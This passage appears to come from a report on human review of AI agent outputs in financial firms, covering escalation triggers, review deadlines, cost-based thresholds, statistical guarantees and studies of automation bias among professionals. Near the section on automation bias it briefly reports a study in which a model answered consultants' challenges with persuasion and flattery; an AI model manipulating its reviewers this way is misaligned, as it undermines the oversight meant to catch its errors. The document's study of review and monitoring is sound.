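The matrix reflects the stakes only through the kind of agent and the type of decision. FSI-AgentGov's trigger definitions are more specific. An investment recommendation goes to a registered representative within 15 minutes, a credit decision to a credit officer, and a transaction over $25,000 to a supervisor within 30 minutes. Legal and tax advice always go to a specialist. Most of these triggers are about customers and their money, so an internal question about e-mail retention would probably match none of them.

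JPMorgan Chase suggests a broader test in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Firms would decide when an agent must defer to a person by considering an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. By that test, the retention answer deserves more care than the label "Inform" implies, because an employee who relies on it could permanently delete e-mails.

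A firm could choose the reviewer by the output's category and subject, and set the deadline by the stakes. The retention answer would then go to the compliance department's records manager, with a short deadline because records might be deleted.

The person who corrects an answer often can't fix what caused the error. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. When an answer fails, the system checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough information, and whether that information exists anywhere in the documentation. If it exists but the search didn't return it, the case goes to the team that runs the search, and if it doesn't exist, to the people who write the documentation. For claim 2, a compliance expert would correct the start date, and one of these teams would deal with the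 missing amendment.

### Eight hours or four

The *Template* has a separate row for low confidence, with half the time limit.

| | Hallucination risk | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conflicting sources or "unsupported claim" flags | Low confidence in a recommendation or action |
| Reviewer | Subject-matter expert | Assigned reviewer |
| Time limit | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Evidence | Source list and output category | Decision log and rationale |

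Both rows have the same severity, and the document gives no reason for the different limits. Experts are probably harder to find at short notice, and a late recommendation or action may do more harm than late information. Only the eight-hour limit applies to the retention answer, because the agent isn't recommending or doing anything.

Both rows would apply if an agent with low confidence and conflicting sources recommended deleting a batch of e-mails. The assigned reviewer could then approve the deletion before the expert sees it. To prevent this, a firm could send such cases directly to the expert, with the four-hour limit.

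FSI-AgentGov's trigger definitions set much shorter time limits. A confidence score below 0.7 triggers a review within 30 minutes, and a score below 0.5 triggers a handover within 15 minutes. The slowest standard tier allows up to four hours, so the eight-hour expert review exceeds the limit of every standard tier.

The eight hours are presumably clock hours, because other rows of the *Template* use business days. A flag raised at 5 p.m. would then be due at 1 a.m. In the sample settings, reviewers work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and people are on call at other times. If nobody is available, the system blocks the request. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the case moves to a backup reviewer and a supervisor is notified. None of these settings releases an output just because its time has run out, which is sensible because outputs would otherwise go out unreviewed in a busy week.

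### Holding the output or releasing it

"Require review" doesn't specify whether the employee can read the answer during those eight hours. In the trigger definitions, "Pause" holds an output until a person approves it, and "Review" lets it proceed but flags it for a later check. Under the "Review" definition, the employee would receive the retention answer at once. But in the same document, the response to low confidence is called "human_review", and there the agent tells the user "Let me verify this information before proceeding", which sounds like a hold. A firm should replace "require review" with either "hold for review" or "release and review later".

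If the firm holds a flagged answer until an expert has reviewed it, the employee may wait a whole working day for one fact, and may well ask a colleague or another chatbot instead. But an employee who gets the answer straight away may act on it, for example by deleting e-mails, before the expert opens the case. JPMorgan Chase considers human involvement especially important for irreversible or high-impact actions, but thinks periodic spot checks may be enough for lower-risk systems. The firm could reasonably hold any output that would leave the firm or that could lead a reader to do something irreversible, and release the rest with a visible note that review is pending. It would also need to record who read each output so that it could tell them about any correction.

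Holding only the flagged claims would work badly here, because the firm would hold claims 1 and 3, which are true, and release claim 2, which is false.

### How many reviews a flag creates

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 80 contain an error. The checker flags 70% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones. The table compares this agent with a better one that has the same checker but produces only 20 faulty outputs. All the rates are invented.

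| | 80 errors | 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 56 | 14 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 92 | 98 |
| Total flags | 148 | 112 |
| Precision | 38% | 12.5% |
| Errors missed | 24 | 6 |
| Review time, at 15 minutes each | 37 hours | 28 hours |
| Review time per error found | 40 minutes | 2 hours |

The better agent makes 75% fewer errors, but review time falls by only 24% because most flags are on sound outputs for both agents. Precision also falls to a third of its former value because errors are rarer, so a manager who judged the checker by precision alone would think it had got worse.

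An expert who spends 15 minutes on each case and takes no breaks can finish 32 cases in eight hours. If 32 cases are already waiting, the next one will miss an eight-hour deadline.

### The framework's three targets

FSI-AgentGov sets these targets for human review, among others:

- Triggers make up less than 10% of all interactions.
- Reviewers approve more than 90% of what they review.
- Unnecessary triggers make up less than 5% of the "Total".

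The agent with 80 errors misses all three targets. Its trigger rate is 14.8%. If reviewers approve exactly the sound outputs, they approve 62% of what they see, so unnecessary triggers make up 9.2% of all outputs. The better agent also misses all three targets.

To test whether a firm can meet the targets together, assume that every trigger leads to one review, that "Total" means all interactions, and that every approval counts as an unnecessary trigger. If *t* is the trigger rate and *a* is the approval rate, the share of unnecessary triggers is *a* × *t*. This has to be below 5% while *a* is above 90%, so

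*t* < 0.05 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6%

The 10% limit on triggers therefore has no effect, because the other two targets already impose a stricter one.

The targets also limit how many errors the reviewers can find. To meet the targets, reviewers must see fewer than 56 of every 1,000 outputs and reject or change fewer than 10% of those, which is at most five. A firm with 80 faulty outputs per 1,000 would therefore have to miss at least 75 of them.

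The assumption that an approval means the trigger was unnecessary is too strict in some cases. A check on a wire transfer may still have been necessary even if the supervisor approves the transfer. The same applies to claim 3, which an expert would approve because it is true, even though it lacked support. But if "Total" means all triggers instead of all interactions, and approvals still count as unnecessary, the targets contradict each other, because they require the share of unnecessary triggers to be both above 90% and below 5%.

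A high approval rate is a poor target for hallucination flags because a firm can reach it by flagging more outputs that are sound or by reviewing carelessly. JPMorgan Chase instead recommends examining approval patterns for signs of rubber-stamping.

### Setting a threshold from costs

A firm can set its threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a missed error. If *p* is the probability that an output contains an error, and the reviewer would always correct it, a review is worth its cost when

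*p* > cost of a review / cost of a missed error

The idea of letting a model decline a case dates back to work by Chow in 1970, according to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). If declining is a fraction *c* as bad as making an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident.

The table applies the rule to the two agents above, with a review cost of $25 and invented costs for a missed error. With 80 errors, a flagged output has a 38% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 2.8% chance. With 20 errors, the chances are 12.5% and 0.7%.

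| Output category | Cost of a missed error | Threshold | Review with 80 errors | Review with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research note | $100 | 25% | Flagged outputs | None |
| Internal policy answer | $500 | 5% | Flagged outputs | Flagged outputs |
| Letter to a customer | $2,000 | 1.25% | All outputs | Flagged outputs |

Flagged policy answers are worth reviewing even when seven out of eight flags are false alarms. Customer letters from the weaker agent are risky enough to review even without a flag, so the flag doesn't change the decision.

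*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a more general rule that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. Reviewers also miss errors, which makes that reduction smaller. If a reviewer corrects only 80% of errors, the threshold for sending policy answers to review rises from 5% to 6.25%.

A firm can estimate *p* by having people review some outputs at each level of a checker's score and counting the errors. The raw score itself can't serve as *p*.

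### When experts can't keep up

Reviewing a case delays every case behind it, so each review adds more total delay when the queue is longer. If an expert finishes one case an hour, the waits for a queue of 10 cases add up to 55 hours, and the waits for a queue of 20 add up to 210.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a case to an expert when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. If an error costs $500 and a review costs $25, the system releases answers that are at least 95% likely to be correct when there is no queue. If a long queue raises the full cost of another review to $100, that threshold falls to 80%.

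In their test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when cases piled up, but none when experts finished each case before the next question arrived. The system uses only a confidence level, not the question itself, so a firm would need to set separate costs for each output category. The researchers also assume that experts are always right. A regulated firm may not want to lower its standards on busy days, and would then have to hire more reviewers or use the agent less.

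Another approach is to fix the number of cases experts review and choose those where review is most useful. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unreviewed. A ranking by estimated risk left 60.5% unreviewed, so better detection could have reduced that share by only half a percentage point.

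They then ranked the answers by the value of reviewing them:

value = risk × ease of repair × impact / cost of review

This queue contained about as many wrong answers as the queue based on risk, but a fixed rule could correct around 102 of them from the available evidence, compared with 43 in the risk-based queue. However, more of the serious errors went unreviewed. The new ranking caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

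That might be the wrong priority for an expert. Software or a junior employee can copy the right number from a cited table, while correcting an overstated conclusion may take someone who knows the subject. The test involved no human reviewers, and the researchers chose the scores for impact and ease of repair themselves.

### What the statistical methods guarantee

Several methods promise more than a threshold chosen by judgement. They make different promises, and each needs particular data.

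| Method | What it promises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | When the model decides a case itself, it agrees with people at a chosen rate | Labelled cases that resemble the new ones |
| Learning to defer | With enough data, training finds the split between model and expert that has the lowest expected cost | Examples of the expert's past decisions |
| Conformal factuality | A chosen share of outputs, on average, contain no incorrect claims | Labelled cases that resemble the new ones, and a reference that settles what is correct |

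Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied selective prediction to judge models that pick the better of two summaries. They started with a strict confidence threshold and gradually lowered it, using 500 labelled cases to estimate how often the judge disagreed with people. They stopped before the upper limit of that estimate exceeded the permitted rate. With a target of 90% agreement, their system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs but decided only 55.7% of the cases. When they instead accepted GPT-4's choice whenever it was at least 90% confident, it decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of runs. The guarantee covers only agreement with people's preferences, which isn't the same as truth.

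Learning to defer takes the expert's abilities into account. When all errors are equally serious, the best rule sends a case to the expert if the expert is more likely than the model to be right. This could help with claim 2, which passes every support check. If experts had often corrected the agent's answers about retention periods, a system trained on those corrections could learn to send them such questions even when the sources seemed to support the answers. But the firm would need enough past corrections on the subject, and Mozannar and Sontag's method doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

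Conformal factuality scores each claim in an output and removes the least certain ones, so that all the remaining claims should be correct in a target share of outputs, such as 80% (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024, *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*). On short biographies by GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims. A claim counts as correct if a chosen reference implies it. If a firm used P1 and P2 as its reference, claim 2 would count as correct and the guarantee would cover it.

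Like the guaranteed catch rate for unsupported citations, this guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested cases that don't. With a threshold based on claims by GPT-4, outputs from other models could fall below the guaranteed level of correctness, especially on mathematics. Correctness also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same share of false claims to the labelled data restored the guaranteed level but left many more outputs empty.

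Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, point out that earlier guarantees limited only the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong, that probability is 10%, but half of the answers users receive are false. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes that a system can satisfy this kind of limit by never answering.

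Xu and colleagues instead set a lower bound on the share of given answers that are correct:

share correct ≥ (share of correct answers kept / share of all answers kept) × overall accuracy

The method includes a small correction for the number of labelled cases. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, and a threshold keeps 90% of its correct answers but only 60% of all its answers, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be correct. In the paper's experiments on six datasets, an average of 75% were correct, so one in four was still wrong. This lower bound treats the model's accuracy on the labelled cases as its true accuracy, which is risky when there are few labelled cases.

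### How AskALCF divides authority

AskALCF, the supercomputer support system, uses a list of 28 rules to assign a cause to each failed answer, such as missing documentation or a bad search. A judge model then searches the documentation and may find a different cause. The judge's finding replaces the original only when the deciding rule belongs to one of seven kinds whose evidence the judge can check. Otherwise, the system records the disagreement for a person to review. Experts must approve every reply to a support ticket and every change to the documentation, but chat answers reach users immediately.

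Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing authority by how often the assigned cause matched the experts' view.

| Who decides the cause | 99 training cases | 45 evaluation cases |
|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | 73% | 64% |
| The judge alone | 80% | 71% |
| The judge, if at least 0.8 confident | 77% | 67% |
| The judge, for the seven kinds of rule | 81% | 71% |

The judge's confidence was a poor guide to when it was useful, because it was often most confident when it agreed with the rules. The judge was most useful when the evidence available to the rules was missing or weak, since it could search for more.

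The judge did equally well without the restriction on the evaluation cases, so the comparison is not evidence that the restriction makes the system more accurate. The researchers chose the restriction because people can inspect the seven conditions and because it limits the damage if the judge gets worse. Both reasons apply equally to a brokerage.

On a larger set of 150 cases, the restricted judge raised the number of cases in agreement with the experts from 108 to 117, and later changes to the system raised it to 123. These counts measure whether the system found the right cause of a failure, so they don't measure recall for factual errors. About two thirds of the cases had a label from only one expert.

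### Sampling outputs without a flag

Jiang and colleagues warn that their accuracy figure doesn't apply to the other 2,024 answers in their data, because they chose the 150 cases to cover different kinds of outcome rather than at random. The problem is worse for a firm that reviews only flagged outputs, because it has no labels for the unflagged ones.

Saketos and colleagues explain that a system learns nothing about an answer it releases without review. If a few early successes lead it to overestimate accuracy at one confidence level, it stops sending those answers to experts and never corrects the estimate. Their algorithm starts by assuming that all answers at every confidence level are wrong, and relaxes that assumption only as reviews accumulate. But they assume that accuracy at each level stays the same. If a firm changes its agent's model, the old reviews may no longer apply, and the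 firm would find this out only through new reviews of unflagged outputs.

The *Spec* calls for samples every month or quarter, and the sample settings in FSI-AgentGov's trigger definitions include a random audit of 10%. Suppose the firm with 80 errors draws 10% of its 852 unflagged outputs, or about 85, and spends another 21 hours reviewing them. Each error in the sample represents about 10 among the unflagged outputs, so two errors would suggest that the checker missed about 20. Since it caught 56, its estimated recall would be 74%, compared with a true recall of 70%.

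One month's sample is too small to rely on. There is about an 8% chance that the experts would find no errors in it, and the firm might then think its checker catches everything. If nothing else changed, combining 12 months of samples would usually put the estimate between about 63% and 78%.

The firm has to draw the sample at random from all unflagged outputs. If it picks suspicious-looking ones, it will overestimate the number of missed errors, and if it leaves out a category such as customer letters, it won't learn about missed errors there. The experts also have to look beyond the source list, because the *Spec*'s checklist covers whether sources support the output, not whether the output is true.

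## What expert reviewers catch and miss

An expert who receives a flagged output has to open the sources, judge whether they support each claim, and use wider knowledge to judge whether the claim is true. The expert then approves, modifies, rejects or escalates the output.

The reviewer's checklist in the *Spec* covers whether claims are supported, the communication and disclosure rules for customer-facing outputs, sensitive data, and the agent's authorised scope. It does not cover whether the claims are true.

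An expert could catch claim 2 by remembering that an amendment changed the start of the retention period. An expert who had forgotten the amendment might still find it if the conflict over claim 1 led them to search for later policies.

But a busy reviewer may check only claims 1 and 3, which were flagged. One who does check claim 2 will find a passage in P1 that states it. An expert who learned the rule before the amendment may also remember the old starting point and feel sure claim 2 is right.

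### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors professionals catch by planting the errors themselves, so they know where each one is. The controlled experiments covered here are nearly all from medicine. In law, courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations, according to an opinion article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. These cases can't show how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing.

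In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians with unaltered advice chose the right main diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the group with the deliberate errors.

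If those figures average all six cases, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those three was about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

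| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. But the suggestions were simulated, and radiologists might trust a tool they use every day more or less than this one.

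A smaller experiment found that experience gave readers stronger protection against the AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

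People seem to do better when asked to look for errors in a text. In a study described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports, such as omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, less senior doctors 80.0% and GPT-4 82.7%. But many of these errors are visible in the wording of the report, whereas claim 2 reads well. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites earlier research in which medical trainees who had to recognise AI hallucinations were right only 55% of the time, and 44.2% in complex cases.

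Wrong advice also does less damage when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them. Using a strict definition, the researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting an AI error. That is 0.2% of all assessments and 10% of the wrong predictions, a far better result than in the mammogram experiment.

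Review can also remove most of the errors from a draft. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was at the visit knows what the patient said, so checking the note is easier than checking a policy answer from memory. According to the paper, clinicians may find omissions especially hard to spot.

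### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

The closest parallel to claim 2 comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer. At every rating, the researchers reminded them to judge support separately from whether they thought the AI's answer was correct.

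Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
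| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the AI was wrong but a source seemed to support it, the physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A compliance expert who only partly remembers the amendment could make the same mistake after reading the passage in P1.

Trusting the sources was reasonable. In the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Because support is good evidence on average, people also trust it when the answer is wrong.

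The sample for wrong AI answers is small, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random. A physician who found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a firm shouldn't assume that linked sources protect against errors like claim 2.

### Highlights, explanations and warnings

Other aids have had mixed results with professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

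A general warning may not help much either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, and experts did too. A "low confidence" label on every agent answer would be just as general, because it doesn't show the reviewer which claim to doubt.

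Experiments with lay participants are harder to apply to expert review. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one that tested disclaimers and highlighting on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. People can solve such problems by reasoning, without knowing a firm's policies. Highlighting might help them choose which steps to recheck, but it couldn't show a compliance officer that an amendment is missing.

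None of the experiments described here measures whether highlights make professionals read the unmarked text less carefully. If they do, highlighting could still be worthwhile, depending on how many errors the checker marks. Suppose an expert with no highlights catches 70% of errors. With highlights, the expert catches 90% of the marked errors but only 50% of the others. If *m* is the share of errors that the checker marks, the expert catches

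0.9*m* + 0.5(1 − *m*)

With highlighting, the expert finds more than 70% of the errors only if the checker marks more than half of them. The checker marks none in the retention answer, so highlighting would make the expert less likely to find the error in claim 2. The percentages are invented.

A firm could test how highlights affect its own reviewers with a design like the one in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with AI results that were deliberately wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The researchers varied how they presented the results, including whether a box appeared. The firm could give its experts the same outputs with and without highlights, some weeks apart, and count the unmarked errors they find each time.

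### Automation bias and the objection to human review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that language models make this bias worse because they write fluently, but notes that the studies it covers didn't test this directly.

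The bias is part of a broader objection to relying on human review. The Mondaq article calls the human in the loop a "myth" and argues that people often can't review AI output properly because there is too much of it, qualified reviewers are expensive, and careful review takes away the speed that led firms to adopt AI. Reviewers also tend to accept what they already expect, which is known as confirmation bias. For example, a lawyer who asks for cases that support an argument is not much inclined to doubt a list that seems to contain them.

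The article is opinion, but the concern about volume is realistic. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. In an eight-hour day with no other work, that leaves less than five minutes for each. The paper also reports that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors.

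Adding an expert doesn't guarantee a better result than using the AI alone. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those who used conventional resources. But they took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 by itself.

Reviewers also make mistakes by distrusting correct outputs. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that, for one of the AI systems tested, physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs and distrusted 37 correct ones. A reviewer who deleted claim 3 because it had no source would make the second kind of mistake. Training reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore reduce some errors and increase others.

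Reviewers who ask the agent to defend its answer may be less likely to spot the problem. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged mistakes in AI output, and the model responded with persuasion, including flattery. A reviewer who doubts claim 2 is safer searching for later policies than asking the agent whether it is sure.

### The March 2026 study of service workers

Axios also reports on a March 2026 paper, Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking*, about why service workers don't check AI-generated content. Axios summarizes the main reason as "no one was paying attention to the errors". Le and Kunz's explanation is more specific. They define "AI complacency" as intentionally neglecting to check AI output, and attribute it mainly to low "monitoring accountability", meaning that employees don't expect to have to justify how they checked the output.

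Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants. Only one specifically recruited service workers, 160 people employed in retail. They read details of customer reviews for a fictional clothing brand, then an AI-generated summary which stated that customers liked the colour options, something the reviews didn't mention. Some participants read that they were responsible for checking the content thoroughly and justifying their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review it. Everyone then accepted or rejected the summary.

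Participants who felt less accountable had higher complacency scores, and each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the false summary by about 1.7. Accountability had no significant effect on acceptance apart from its effect on complacency. Experience in retail made no significant difference.

Calling accountability the "primary driver" seems too strong. In the retail experiment, it explained only about 6% of the variation in complacency. The analysis also used how accountable people felt instead of their assigned group, so conscientious people may have both felt more accountable and checked more carefully. The results concern what makes people more likely to accept an error, so they don't give the share of errors reviewers catch.

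Two of the other experiments are relevant to how a firm organises review, although their participants played roles online and weren't experts. In one, low accountability increased complacency, but the effect was significant only when the task was complex and the workload was heavy.

In the other, participants handled a warranty claim with a misleading AI-written letter. Some read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedures, and others on the result. Complacent participants were more inclined to trust the incorrect letter when the company judged procedure, but not when it judged results. A firm that assesses its experts only on whether they meet the eight-hour limit is judging procedure, and may get punctual but careless approvals.

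How a firm describes its agents may also affect who feels responsible. Fortune (2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group study in which nearly a third of managers presented AI as a teammate or employee. People were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes at work. Naming an expert on every approval would at least show who made the decision.

### Making review more reliable

Fewer flags would give experts more time for each case, which Le and Kunz's result on workload suggests could help. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compares experts with long queues to experts with short ones. The remaining flags should also be more accurate, so that reviewers find real errors often enough to keep looking. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with ten correct suggestions, and a reviewer who has approved 50 sound outputs in a row may well expect to approve the next one.

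Showing the relevant passage beside each claim may also help. The physicians' improvement in the dermatology test is encouraging, but they saw the AI's answer and its sources together, so we can't tell how much the sources contributed. The display should also include each policy's date and any newer policy, because claim 2 would look sound to a reviewer who saw only the sentence in P1.

Another option is to ask experts for their own judgement before showing them the flag, or even the agent's answer. An expert asked "When does the retention period start?" has to remember the rule or look it up, and may find the amendment. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

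Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's answer may still defer to it. Every physician in the test by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. But by recording first answers, the firm can see when a reviewer has changed their mind, and it could send those cases to a second expert. Answering first takes longer, so the firm could use this method only for high-stakes outputs.

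A firm can measure what reviewers catch by planting outputs with known errors in the review queue and counting how many the experts correct. It removes these outputs before anyone can use them. Some of the planted errors should be false claims that a source supports, such as an answer based on a policy whose amendment the firm has deliberately left out. If every planted error is an unsupported claim, a reviewer could catch them all and still miss false claims that have a supporting source.

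Small tests give only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests may make them more careful, which is useful as long as the tests continue.

### When experts disagree

Expert reviewers don't always agree. One may reject claim 2 because of the amendment, while another who doesn't know about it approves the claim. Finding the amendment settles that disagreement. Reviewers have a harder time settling whether a vague sentence in a policy supports a claim, or whether leaving out a minor exception makes an answer misleading.

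As with judge models, a majority vote helps most when the experts' mistakes are independent. If each of three experts is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if two of the three learned the retention rule before the amendment, they will outvote the third and confirm the false claim. For factual questions, a firm should probably ask the experts for the document they relied on before it counts their votes.

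Disagreement also makes the labels used to score checkers less reliable. Even GANDR's two legally trained annotators chose different labels for about one claim in nine. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false. The expert recognises 45 of the 50 but also labels 19 true claims as false, so 64 claims are labelled false. A perfect checker would flag only the 50 claims that are actually false. Scored against the expert's labels, its precision would be 90% (45/50) and its recall 70% (45/64).

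To avoid rejecting a good checker because of the first expert's mistakes, a firm could have a second expert review the claims on which the checker and the first expert disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree. If the second expert reviewed only the disagreements, errors that the other two both missed would stay in the labels.

### Using reviewers' decisions to adjust the flags

Reviewers' decisions can show a firm where to set its threshold. The *Spec* asks for approval and correction rates at each confidence level, and for changes to thresholds to go through change management. The firm could do the same for the checker's scores. Here is an invented month with 1,000 outputs, in which the checker flags every output with a score below 0.5 and experts review only the flagged ones:

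| Lowest support score | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Above 0.5 | 850 | 0 | Unknown |

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would save 100 reviews and miss only five more errors. Suppose experts also review a random 85 of the 850 unflagged outputs and find four errors. That suggests about 40 errors among all 850, more than in all the flagged outputs. The error rate is about 5%, the same as in the middle group, so a score of 0.3 is no more reason for concern than a score of 0.9. Lowering the threshold might still make sense, but the firm also needs another kind of check, perhaps one that looks for outdated sources.

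When experts review only flagged outputs, they see the checker's false alarms but not the errors it missed. Their decisions therefore give a firm reasons to flag less and hardly ever a reason to flag more. If the firm retrains its checker on these decisions, the new version will learn to avoid the old one's false alarms but will get no examples of the errors the old one missed.

Approvals can also be wrong. If an expert checks only claim 3 and approves the retention answer, the firm may record all four claims as correct. A checker trained on that record would learn that P1 is a reliable source on when the period starts. The record should show which claims the expert checked, and the firm should leave the others unlabelled.

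Planted test cases give a rough correction for errors that reviewers miss:

estimated errors = errors found / share of planted errors caught

If experts catch 70% of the errors planted in a set of outputs and also find 28 natural ones, the outputs probably contained about 40 natural errors. With only 20 planted errors, the plausible range is about 32 to 61. The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to notice than natural ones, as they often are for automatic checkers.
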